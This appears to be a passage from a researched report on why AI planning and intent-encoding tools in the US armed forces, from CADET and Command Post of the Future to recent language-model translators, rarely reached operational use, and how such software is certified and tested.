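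*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes software that holds a digital map of the terrain and tracks the aircraft's position and velocity. When the software calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the flight controls roll the wings level and pull up. In the version that FlightGlobal described during earlier flight tests, the pilot chose a minimum height above the terrain before the mission, and the software constantly checked the predicted path against that height.

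This covers only one thing a pilot wants, which is to avoid hitting the ground, whatever the mission. The software can express that aim entirely in distances and times, without a model of the attack, the target or the reason for flying low.

Low flight is still a difficulty because fighter pilots do it on purpose. An early pull-up could spoil an attack or lift the aircraft into enemy fire, and after a few of these a pilot would switch the system off. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing unwanted activations above recovering the aircraft. The engineers worked out which activations pilots would consider unwanted partly by having pilots trigger a recovery by hand.

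This order, which seems odd for a safety device, largely removed the need to guess the pilot's intent. The software waits until almost the last moment at which a pull-up would still work. A pilot who is flying low deliberately should have pulled up by then, so the software can rely on geometry and time. The helicopter associate's estimator had no comparable shortcut and had to use patterns in the crew's behaviour to tell a surprise encounter from a planned attack.

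Proving that the system worked took decades. Engineers began developing automatic recovery on a research F-16 in the 1980s, and in 1995 it saved that aircraft from a crash. In 1998 a newer F-16 flew at the ground and at the sides of mountains in more than 350 tests. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, a later series added 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. On the last flight, a Lockheed engineer who had worked on the design since 1989 watched the aircraft raise dust from the desert floor without setting off the system. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) describes a squadron still testing it more than 25 years after the work started. Fielding began in autumn 2014.

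Certification cannot explain all of that time, because the Air Force took another 16 years to field the system after the 1998 flights went well. The system is still a discouraging precedent for certifying a planner, because it encodes only one wish, which every pilot shares in every situation, and proving it took thousands of recoveries. The forecasts that it would prevent 95 or 98 per cent of such crashes were goals set before it entered service, so they don't show how well it performed there.

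### A simple program that overrules a complex one

The ground-collision system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but it doesn't otherwise assess the pilot's flying. Engineers can use the same approach with a planner. Even if the planner is too complicated to verify, a much simpler program can monitor what the vehicle is doing and override the planner.

The Department of Defense calls this run-time assurance and describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. On a driverless supply truck, for example, the monitor might hold a map of the permitted area, a speed limit and a minimum distance from people. It intervenes only if the planner's command would take the truck outside those limits, in which case it stops the truck or switches to a backup controller. Engineers can then focus their proof on the monitor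 and replace the planner without repeating all of it. The record of interventions also gives the approving authority evidence from real operation.

The monitor uses computing power, adds complexity and needs verification of its own. The hardest part of this approach is defining the safe boundary and checking it continuously while the vehicle moves. The F-16's boundary is the ground, which engineers can map, but a battalion's boundary at a river would include the losses the commander will accept, which can't be mapped.

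An override also needs a safe fallback action. An F-16 can climb, and a truck can usually stop. A battalion with half its vehicles across a river may be in more danger if it halts than if it carries on with a poor plan. A monitor can keep a planning program from sending units across a phase line or into a minefield, but armed forces could already encode those limits and rules. It cannot check whether the river crossing still serves the division's purpose.

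Approving systems in stages is another way around the problem. Under the guidebook's task-based certification, an autonomous system is approved for particular tasks first, then for more as it proves reliable, much as a trainee gains qualifications. Planning software might start with daytime supply runs on known roads. This would bring some planning software into service, but the novel situations for which commanders write intent would be approved last.

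### A new test manual and a smaller test office

The Pentagon's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems are recent. *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on 9 December 2024. It requires test organisations to keep a set of test cases that the developers never see, including cases unlike those on which the system was trained. They must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it has left the conditions it was designed for. Testing continues after fielding, because the system, its data or the enemy may change. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature. Autonomous weapons also need the senior review in DoD Directive 3000.09.

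Less than six months later, on 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that had issued the manual. He justified them in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by pointing to redundant functions that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for each unit add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth, citing another page of the same review, put the starting figure at 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, partly for reasons other than the cuts.

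Officials told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. For about two months they lacked access to test data that a contractor had managed. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, since the services carry out the tests themselves.

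Some programmes escape most of this oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, falls outside the office's formal mandate. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route were under its oversight in February 2026. The department has also been slow to modernise its test policies. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles. According to the letter, the department had acted on none of them by August 2026.

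These changes came decades after the early programmes stopped, so they can't explain what happened to those programmes. They may eventually show how much testing holds back new programmes. If oversight was the main barrier, planning systems should now reach units faster. But unusual systems need testers who understand them, and a shortage of such testers could delay approval or let systems through with unrecorded faults.

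### How far the explanation reaches

Airworthiness rules cannot explain why these planning aids were absent from headquarters. SHAKEN and Disciple ran on desktop computers and gave their output to officers, who could reject it, so a bad plan could not cause a crash unless someone ordered it. The autonomy guidebook leaves out decision aids that "do not physically act". DART and SOFTools were also free of airworthiness rules and did reach operations, so lighter rules did not determine which headquarters tools succeeded.

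Headquarters software does need other approvals. It has to meet security requirements before it can connect to a military network, and security rules had already slowed the Navy's shipboard planner. If the department buys the software as a formal programme, the operational test rules also apply, and a planning aid that uses machine learning could now come under the 2024 manual. Nothing suggests that SHAKEN or Disciple got far enough to fail such a test.

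Certification is a more plausible explanation for cockpit systems, though there is little direct evidence for it. The Pilot's Associate ran into technical limits and a shortage of money before anyone had to certify it. The first edition of MIL-HDBK-516 appeared in 2002, three years after the Army's helicopter programme ended, although the services had approval procedures before then. The helicopter associate would probably have had difficulty passing them. It changed the display according to its estimate of what the crew was doing, and a wrong guess at low altitude could have replaced route markings when the pilots needed them. Engineers would have had to treat that as a serious hazard and prove how software that relied on such guesses would behave.

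An expected bill of that size may have discouraged the services from buying associates, or kept engineers from proposing functions that act without human approval. Such decisions leave few records, so the effect is hard to measure. Poor test results also do not always keep a system out, since the Army fielded Patriot despite them.

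## Why did tools that worked in trials go no further?

In fiscal year 2000, U.S. Army officers tried a set of programs that turned a sketch of an attack into a detailed battle plan. The officers changed few of the entries in these plans, and the researchers expected the Army to deploy such tools soon. The Army instead fielded thousands of Command Post of the Future systems, which gave people a shared map where they drew and interpreted the plans themselves.

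One possible reason is that the person who encodes an order gets little benefit from doing so. When a brigade planner writes an order to seize a bridge, a prose version only has to be clear to a human reader. In a structured format, the planner must also pick each unit, place and task from a fixed list and link the "why" to another entry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this takes an extra 30 minutes but saves each of four battalion staffs 40 minutes, because their software can read the order and start working out routes and timings. The brigade saves 130 minutes overall, but the planner loses 30 minutes at the busiest point of the operation.

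The battalions save that time only if their software accepts the format. Otherwise, their staffs read the order and type what they need into their own systems, and the planner's half hour of work saves them no time. A battalion that installs the software first gains nothing until its brigade sends structured orders. Artillery staffs avoid this problem because the people who fill in a targeting table also use it.

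A trial doesn't show how hard a tool is to adopt, because the experimenters install every program, train every user and run the whole process, from first sketch to finished plan, in one building. The officers then go back to units that have no such setup.

### From a sketch to a plan in one building

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes the Army's experiment. A brigade's planning staff had four or five main officers, who often worked in a tent attached to their vehicles, drawing on acetate sheets over a map. The commander gave them the intent, the concept of the operation and the end state. They turned these into courses of action, each with a sketch and a written statement, then spent two to eight hours working through who would do what and when, and how the enemy might respond. They recorded the result in a synchronization matrix, a table with time along the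 top and kinds of activity, such as manoeuvre, supply and intelligence, down the side.

Much of the work was calculation, such as working out how many supplies the units would use and how long they would take to move. Staffs also lost time re-entering information. An officer could redraw the sketch in PowerPoint, but software could not recognize an arrow on the slide as an attack, so the next person had to enter the plan again.

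The Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, joined several existing prototypes into one chain, the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System (ICCES). Some of the prototypes had received money from DARPA's High-Performance Knowledge Bases project. Officers drew the sketch in a program from Northwestern University, pressing a button to identify each item before they drew it so that the computer did not have to recognise shapes. A second program helped them build the written statement from ready-made sentence parts and filled in units and tasks from the sketch. Officers had to supply the purpose themselves, because a sketch shows where a force is going but seldom why. A third program merged the two descriptions and removed contradictions.

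The merged description went to CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which did most of the planning. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how CADET took a typical input of two to 20 high-level tasks, broke each one into smaller actions, assigned units and routes, scheduled everything, and estimated losses and fuel. It could produce a plan with up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

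CADET also planned for enemy action. If one friendly unit had to pass through another's positions, one of its rules covered the risk that enemy artillery might fire on the crowded units. CADET then added that fire to the plan, along with a task to find the guns and another to shoot back. It stopped after three steps of action, reaction and counteraction, because the developers found that a fourth added detail but was not useful.

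CADET could use a little of the commander's purpose. An entry for an attack had a slot for its intent, and a unit advancing to seize an objective responded differently to an enemy on its route than a unit making a feint. When a plan broke a limit, for example because supplies ran short, the program finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem, leaving people to judge whether the risk was acceptable. The developers had noticed that officers often knew a way round such a problem or would accept the risk to reach the objective.

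### Eight officers at Fort Leavenworth

Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, spent three days on the experiment. None had a technical background. On the first day they had four hours of training, much of it on passing files between the programs and avoiding crashes. The researchers then divided them into two groups of four with roughly equal tactical and computer skills.

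On the second day both groups received the same scenario. One planned by hand and the other used ICCES. Each had to deliver three sketches and statements, and a synchronization matrix for the course of action it liked best. On the third day the groups swapped roles and planned for a new scenario of similar difficulty. Kott and colleagues later described two teams of eight, but according to the original account, which details the training and grouping, there were eight officers in all.

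The officers using ICCES changed only 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in the matrix. Estimates of how long the mission would take and how many soldiers would be lost were much the same for both groups' plans. The researchers found no sign that the computer had made the plans less imaginative, which had been one of the Army's worries. This is unsurprising, because the officers invented the course of action themselves and the software only filled in the details.

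Rasch and colleagues took the small number of edits as agreement with the plan. They also report that the officers found the computer's matrix hard to understand. Its layout was familiar, but it was unusually large and detailed, and the researchers suspected that such a table works as shorthand for one's own thinking but is a poor way to follow someone else's. This difficulty casts doubt on their reading of the edits, because an officer who cannot follow a plan has few grounds for changing it. Some of the unedited entries may have been ones that nobody had checked.

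The time savings came only when CADET turned the sketch into a schedule, which Rasch and colleagues estimated could shorten the analysis by several hours. Drawing the sketch on the computer might take as long as drawing it by hand, so a staff that installed only the sketching tool might have saved no time. Rasch and colleagues wrote that "none of the ICCES components alone can deliver time-savings".

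The three researchers did not claim statistical validity. There were too few runs, personalities may have affected the groups, and the group that worked by hand first had a day in which it could have forgotten its training. Two of the researchers also had a stake in the result, since Kott's company owned CADET and Forbus's laboratory had made the sketching tool. The researchers still concluded that the technology was mature enough to deploy in the near future, on a handheld device that an officer would use routinely.

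### CADET against human staffs

A separate test gave firmer evidence about the quality of CADET's plans. Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the matrices human staffs had drawn up at the time. They had CADET plan the same attacks, and a retired officer edited the results, changing no more than 3 per cent of the entries.

Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, graded the plans without knowing where they came from. To keep any dislike of computers from affecting the grades, the researchers made a disguised copy of each plan. They gave human plans a machine's uniform style and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to CADET's. Each judge read four plans from four different scenarios. A grade of 5 out of 10 meant typical Army quality.

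CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, a difference too small to mean anything. But with 36 readings in all and a standard deviation of about 2, the test could easily have missed a real difference of a whole grade. The human plans scored 3.9 in their original style and about 5.0 after the researchers had tidied them up without changing their content. That larger difference could also be chance, but it shows how imprecise the grading was. The safest reading is that CADET's plans were not obviously worse.

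Plans were certainly faster to make with CADET. Kott and colleagues estimated that a plan took about 16 person-hours without it, relying on people who had seen similar exercises because nobody had kept records. With CADET, a plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including editing. The paper calls this a difference of almost two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 40.

The 0.4 figure excludes the time it took to enter the sketch and statement. Kott and colleagues left it out because, in a realistic digital headquarters, that information would reach the planning staff in digital form. This assumes that somebody has encoded it earlier in the process, a step that armies lacked.

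Including the entry time would not have erased CADET's advantage. Officers using another tool, SHAKEN, needed one to two hours to enter a plan. If CADET's users had needed as long, and all of it had been extra work, they would still have spent about 1.4 to 2.4 person-hours instead of 16. So a staff that drew its own sketches and then used the plan would have saved a lot of time without waiting for any other unit. At Fort Leavenworth the same four officers did both jobs. This is evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that encoding never benefits the person who does it enough to justify the work.

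In an ordinary brigade, the commander usually supplies the course of action and the staff expands it. Commanders would have had to draw on a computer for their staffs, or someone would have had to redraw their paper sketches. Subordinate battalions and supply units worked from written orders, so the staff then had to turn CADET's finished plan back into text, a step ICCES did not automate.

Whether CADET reached the field also depended on what the Army did with the systems around it. Its developers gave it only a minimal user interface because they expected the Army to install it inside a larger system. DARPA used it in the Command Post of the Future programme, and an Army laboratory at Fort Huachuca in Arizona connected it to an intelligence system. The developers also built demonstrations for scouts, drones, robot forces and terrorist attacks in cities. Even so, Kott and colleagues say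 only that CADET showed promise of reaching routine use in the field.

### Command Post of the Future

DARPA's original plan for Command Post of the Future was much closer to ICCES than to the product soldiers received. Nextgov's *DOD launches high-tech command post project* describes a four-year, $20 million effort, due to start in fiscal year 1999, to halve the number of people in a command post. The system would use speech recognition and intelligent agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A commander would ask aloud where the enemy was, and the computer would answer in the commander's own language.

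About a year and a half into the work, DARPA's programme manager, Ward Page, told the journalist Wilson that he thought only seven of the about 1,100 people in a division's decision-making teams made decisions. The others, he said, knew which buttons to press to get answers. So he wanted to move as many staff functions as possible into software and leave a team of three to seven. He said the riskiest part was context management, the software that would select the information a commander needed at a given moment.

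That job requires some grasp of what the commander is trying to do, and the early design provided for it. *Command Post of the Future* (Emami, 2005), the final report of a contractor that ran many of the programme's experiments, describes an architecture with the Cyc knowledge base, software to interpret sketches and a component to estimate the intentions of several users at once. One stated aim was to capture courses of action in order to pass on the commander's intent. A working group wanted software that could repeat a plan back to the commander, as a subordinate does in a briefing, and understand the plan's intent as well as its tasks. In the bridge example, such software would understand at least the goal, and perhaps the purpose.

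The experiments that followed moved steadily away from this. In 2000 the programme held week-long events called Block Parties to identify the most promising technologies, and after the fourth the contractor concluded that some of the sensors and other equipment were not mature enough to keep. A new series from March 2001 focused on officers working together on shared displays. In the last series, from September 2002, retired and serving officers used incoming reports to work out what the enemy was doing. A few years earlier, DARPA had given a similar job to software in its knowledge-base project.

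Officers strongly influenced the change. Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal, Vol.17, No.1, Issue 17* (2010) carries an account by people who worked on the programme, including the general who led its transfer to the Army and a former DARPA manager. The first phase explored artificial intelligence agents and inference engines. Senior Army and Marine officers then gave DARPA "some very specific guidance" about its high-tech command theatre, though the account does not record what it was. Retired officers began working beside the engineers in repeated exercises.

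None of these accounts describes a decision to drop the reasoning software, so the cause has to be partly inferred. Immature technology and the method of development are both likely reasons. When officers try a prototype every few months, engineers tend to improve whatever the officers can already use. A shared map was useful even when rough, but a program that guessed the commander's intentions had to be right most of the time before anyone would want it.

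### Six thousand shared maps

In autumn 2003 DARPA showed the system to Major General Peter Chiarelli, whose 1st Cavalry Division was about to go to Iraq. He asked to take it along, although it had never run outside exercises and its builders had done little to harden it for field use. In March 2004 DARPA's team installed it in the division's headquarters and each brigade headquarters. According to Defense Acquisition University's journal, there were 47 copies in the field that June and 5,794 by July 2009.

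The software that soldiers used showed friendly and enemy positions on a shared map that everyone on the network could mark. *Command Post of the Future Wins Outstanding US Government Program Award* (Romanelli, 2009) lists its main functions as the map in two or three dimensions, shared and personal workspaces, a time slider for rehearsing force movements, and live collaboration among hundreds of users. It lists no program that drafts plans or estimates what a commander intends.

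*Command Post of the Future program nears fielding of 6,000th unit* (Walker, 2009) describes one use of the system. A patrol reported a roadside bomb to the division by radio, and the operations centre put it on the map so that other units nearby could go to help or stay away. One lieutenant compared the system to an instant messenger. Soldiers could also talk over it, but they preferred typing because people did not interrupt one another when typing.

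The shared map, too, became more useful as more people used it, and would have been of little use to a single headquarters. Yet the Army fielded it. Chiarelli could order a whole division to adopt the system at once, so no brigade had to go first. Adopting it also took little extra work, because staffs already marked bombs and units on maps. The system now showed each mark to everyone immediately. Because people read the marks, they didn't need fixed meanings that a program could reason from.

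So a tool that depends on other users can still enter service, but that dependence becomes an obstacle when nobody with authority over the whole chain wants the tool, or when users have to do extra work long before they see a return. A commander of Chiarelli's rank could have imposed CADET on his division too, but his brigades would have had to learn a stricter way of drawing plans before they saw any benefit.

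The shared map did carry some formal content. It exchanged information with the Army's other command systems using standard tactical graphics, symbols those systems could already process. One version supported 41 of them and the next supported many more. As with the air tasking order, the Army encoded the parts of a plan that many systems needed to exchange and left the reasoning behind them to people.

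### Battle Management Language

Battle Management Language was meant to standardise that exchange and to include the reasons for an order. It grew out of the failure to convert Army operation orders for the 1997 simulation exercise. Kleiner and Carey, who had worked on those orders, proposed the language in 2001 with Hieb and others. Hieb later helped to write its grammar. The plan was for real units, simulated units and eventually robots to receive orders in the same unambiguous terms, taken from doctrine.

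Two NATO research groups took up the idea. The first, MSG-048, finished in 2009 with an experiment in which command systems from several member countries sent orders to simulations from several countries, and the simulations sent back reports in the same language. The second, MSG-085, continued until 2014 and also dealt with starting conditions, so that a headquarters and a simulation would begin with the same units in the same places. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published a first standard for the language in 2014 and a successor, C2SIM, in 2020. C2SIM covers orders, reports and starting conditions together.

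There is little public evidence that any armed force has used either standard to command real units in operations. The main use is still connecting command systems to simulations, probably because this cuts staffing costs. An exercise centre that connects the two needs far fewer people to type orders into the simulation. A brigade gets no such saving when it sends an order to a human battalion, because the battalion can read prose.

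A standard also helps only when enough systems use it. Suppose an alliance wants to connect command systems to simulations. Without a standard, each pair needs its own translation program. With one, each system needs a single translator to and from the common language:

| Command systems | Simulations | Translators without a standard | Translators with a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
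| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 11 |

For one country with one command system and one simulation, the standard doubles the work. It saves labour only with about five or more systems, and the saving is spread over countries that each pay for their own translators. Research groups could reach that number because they brought many nations' systems into one experiment, much as the laboratory at Fort Leavenworth had brought every link of ICCES into one building. A national programme office pays for its own system from its own budget, so it mainly faces the first case, where the standard adds work.

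The translators also do not solve the problem Tolk and colleagues identified, which is that each simulation interprets the terms in its own way. Even an order translated perfectly through the language may produce a different battle in each simulation, and this matters much more in a real operation than in training.

### Money, procurement and replacement

A tool can also fail because nobody has the budget to buy it, as nearly happened to Command Post of the Future. When it went to Iraq, DARPA planned to stop paying for it at the end of the division's tour. The Army had no money set aside for the system, no approved requirement for it and no office to run it. Under a 2004 agreement, DARPA contributed $13.5 million and the Army $37.5 million, and DARPA kept primary control for two years. Before the Army would take over, the system had to serve 200 users, run on ordinary tactical communications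 and exchange data with existing command systems. It met these conditions, and the Army formally took it over in April 2006.

This was possible because there was a war on and a general wanted the software. ICCES had neither advantage. Its money came from an Army scheme for trying out concepts, and most of CADET's early funding came from small-business research contracts. Such contracts pay for a prototype, but someone else has to budget for fielding, training and support years in advance. Navy researchers have had similar difficulty getting their work into command systems, because the offices that maintain those systems have a different job from the laboratories that invent things.

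Most military research stops at this point, whatever its subject. A Pentagon workshop in 1999 found that only about 25 per cent of the armed services' science and technology programmes went on to development and acquisition. If five projects, such as SHAKEN, Disciple, CADET and the two associate systems for pilots, each had that same chance, all five would fail about 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵), even if encoding intent posed no special obstacle. The projects were not really independent of one another, and somebody could choose a different list, but a handful of failures is only weak evidence of such an obstacle.

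The fielded systems also keep changing. The Army added Command Post of the Future to an older program, the Maneuver Control System, and hoped to make it the common front end for all its command software. *The Soldier's Network* (December 2014), from the manufacturer, General Dynamics Mission Systems, counts more than 20,000 copies deployed or in use and describes a three-phase move to a web-based replacement. Later, the U.S. Army's *Army streamlines warfighting functions inside command post* presented the new Command Post Computing Environment, which would let the Army retire the stand-alone version. A planning tool or a Battle Management Language translator built for any one of these programs would have needed rebuilding for the next, and its owners would have had to fund the work each time.

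Money and replacement would hold back any new command software, so they don't explain why the Army paid to scale up a shared map but left out the automated planner that DARPA had tried with it. By 2009 the map was running on nearly 6,000 machines, and the Army planned to publish interfaces so that other companies could add modules. CADET's developers had wanted a host system like this, with staffs already connected and officers already drawing on it. But the sketches on those machines were still mostly lines and labels for people to read, and somebody would have had to specify what each one meant before a planner could use them.

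## Do language models remove the cost of encoding intent?

A language model, a program trained mainly on text, can now do much of the work of encoding intent. An officer types or speaks an order in ordinary English, and the model writes the structured version that a planning program needs. People had to do this by hand for DARPA's 1997 simulation exercise.

### A form that no officer has to fill in

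Suppose a brigade commander says, "Second Battalion, take the bridge by six so that division can get across." A language model turns this into a task-level entry, with separate fields for the unit, action ("seize"), object, time and reason. Conventional software can then check that the Second Battalion exists, that the bridge is on the map, that 0600 has not already passed and that "seize" has an object. If the entry passes, a planner works out routes and timings from it. The formal representation is still used as the model's output format, but the officer never has to pick a task from a menu.

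Engineers still use conventional software to check language models' output because the models make plausible-sounding mistakes. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of systems that assign missions to drones, reports that models can invent constraints, misread map descriptions and ignore battery or weather limits. It recommends treating the model's output as a candidate for other programs to test. In *One For All* (2025), a model turns a plain-language request into a mission plan for farm robots, and software rejects any plan that doesn't fit a predefined template.

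The most fully documented design comes from spaceflight. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a spacecraft that inspects another one at close range. An operator might ask it to drift towards the target, stay close for one orbit and then withdraw, all within five orbits, and to put saving fuel ahead of getting a good view. A language model records those wishes and marks everything else as unspecified. A planner then sets the unspecified details, in this case 2.5 orbits for the approach and 1.5 for the withdrawal, and an optimiser computes the flight path. No later stage may overwrite what the operator stated.

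The blanks leave decisions open, as a mission order does. If a model filled them in with guesses, it would take those decisions away from the planner, which has more information about orbits.

### How often is the translation right?

Takubo and colleagues tested their translator on 300 commands. They built each mission specification and then generated the wording from templates, so they knew what every command meant. A translation counted as correct only if the whole specification matched. They used one set of 100 commands to help write the model's instructions. Another set contained new missions in the same style of wording, and a third used the clipped style of radio traffic.

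| Translator | Set used in development | New missions, same style | New missions, radio style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (large model) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (compact model) | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B (compact model) | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

The hand-written rules beat both compact models until the wording changed, a small-scale example of an old weakness in rule-based systems. The large model did not have this weakness. The compact models matter because they need only about 10 gigabytes of memory, so they could run on a vehicle that has lost its link to headquarters.

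The test was easier than battlefield use would be, because each command had one correct reading and used only manoeuvres already in the system. Real intent statements are often muddled, like those in Shattuck and Woods's study, and even a perfect translation would preserve the confusion.

A wrong translation can also produce a trajectory that the spacecraft can fly. With the hand-written rules, 85 of the 100 radio-style commands produced a workable trajectory, but only 60 produced one that satisfied the command. In the other 25 cases, the spacecraft would have flown the wrong manoeuvre.

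Automatic checking catches some errors. When the checker found an inconsistency, it returned the faulty specification to the compact Qwen model for correction, and up to two rounds of correction raised the score on the development set from 75 to 88 per cent. Further rounds did not raise it, because the remaining mistakes were mostly well-formed specifications with the wrong meaning. In the bridge order, similar software would reject a missing time but accept 0800 instead of 0600, or the next bridge downstream instead of the intended one. Asking the model for five translations instead of three made it more likely that at least one was correct, but the model was no better at choosing among them.

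There is less evidence from military systems. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) observe in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security restrictions limit public evaluation of systems that automate planning from start to finish. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a military setting, a simulated checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. Four small open models were run on a desktop processor. For each command, the software looks up the three most similar rules in a database and adds the position and battery level of each vehicle. The model proposes a decision and then, under different instructions, judges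 whether it complies with the rules. Gemma-2B, the smallest of the four, had a 100 per cent success rate and took 4.17 seconds.

That perfect score comes from a short list of commands. A system that fails one command in ten will complete ten in a row correctly about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Using the same model as translator and judge is a weak safeguard, since a model that misinterprets "east" when translating may well make the same mistake when judging.

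Outside the armed forces, researchers disagree about what counts as a correct translation. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026), which covers teams of aerial drones and robot boats, scores whether a plan is valid separately from whether the vehicles carry it out in simulation. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) has models fly ten missions through a real autopilot and judges success from the flight evidence. These tests are useful for checking execution, but a drone can fly a plan flawlessly even if the model misread the request.

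*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models* (Flerlage, Acker and Kao, 2025) tested seven older models on nine everyday phone or computer tasks, with each model attempting each task once. The models wrote short programs to do the tasks, and each succeeded on seven or eight. One wrote correct code for a five-second pause but never ran it. Another, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, responded with a question to the user. Every model failed to summarise a Wikipedia article. Some of these failures were on tasks that people find trivial, so an officer could not safely assume that simple orders need no checking.

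### What 97 per cent per field adds up to

Per-field accuracy overstates how reliably a language model translates whole orders. If an order has 12 fields, the model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, then all 12 will be right about 69 per cent of the time (0.97¹²). To get 95 per cent of whole orders right, the model would need about 99.6 per cent accuracy on every field. A brigade order with 12 fields for each of four battalions has 48 fields, and at 97 per cent per field it would be free of mistakes only about 23 per cent of the time.

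Errors are probably not independent, however. On new missions in the familiar style, the Qwen model got about 90 per cent of the fields right and 78 per cent of the whole commands. If errors were independent, only 73 per cent of commands would be entirely right with three fields each, and 43 per cent with eight, about the number in the inspection command above. The mistakes must therefore have clustered in a minority of commands. This helps whoever checks the output, because an order that is wrong in several places is easier to spot than one with a single wrong digit.

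### Plans written from a briefing

Drawing up candidate plans is harder than translating an order, and the U.S. Air Force has published results from trials of software that does it. Its DASH experiments in Las Vegas compared software from several companies with military planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in DASH-2 the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. An official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025), reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as the staff, so the two accounts probably counted differently.

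Some of the DASH-2 plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, from the team behind the experiment, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The companies had only two weeks to build their tools.

The results of DASH-3, held in autumn 2025, were much better. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software's recommendations came up to 90 per cent faster, and the best of several tools scored 97 per cent. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing whose squadron helped run the trial.

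The comparison also put the human participants at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages beforehand, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon data, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure.

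CADET was already producing plans in seconds around 2000, so speed was not new. Software that could read a briefing without people preparing it first would be new, but DASH-3 is weaker evidence that tools can do this than its headline figure suggests. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the company with the best tool "had normalized all the data" and "had translated all the narratives". In other words, its staff had prepared the briefing for the machine, much as knowledge engineers used to. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute.

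### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The most direct attempt to field software that translates intent is a Pentagon competition. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a prize of up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Companies compete in increasingly difficult sprints, and any that fail a sprint drop out. The unit promised follow-on contracts to those that perform well, which would give them the buyer that CADET lacked.

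Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then the warfare group's director, wanted operators to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. In the terms of the bridge example, that reaches the goal level. The sample commands are more modest. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives one that places five craft in a formation, and another that tells vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. A translator might encode the second like this:

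> **hold** | carried out by: all vehicles | place: current position | limit: save battery | until: further orders | exception: threat crosses Line Bravo | action on exception: not stated

A human subordinate would probably know from the briefing whether to report the threat, withdraw or open fire. The command itself includes neither that instruction nor a reason for holding the position. If a translator fills the last field with "attack", it invents an order to use force. If it leaves the field blank, the software has to ask or follow a standing rule.

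*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, says that at least two of the successful bids include OpenAI's technology. Two unnamed people said the technology would only convert commanders' spoken words into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. One source said OpenAI would supply only its open-source model, not its most advanced ones. OpenAI's spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said that two existing partners had chosen to use the model.

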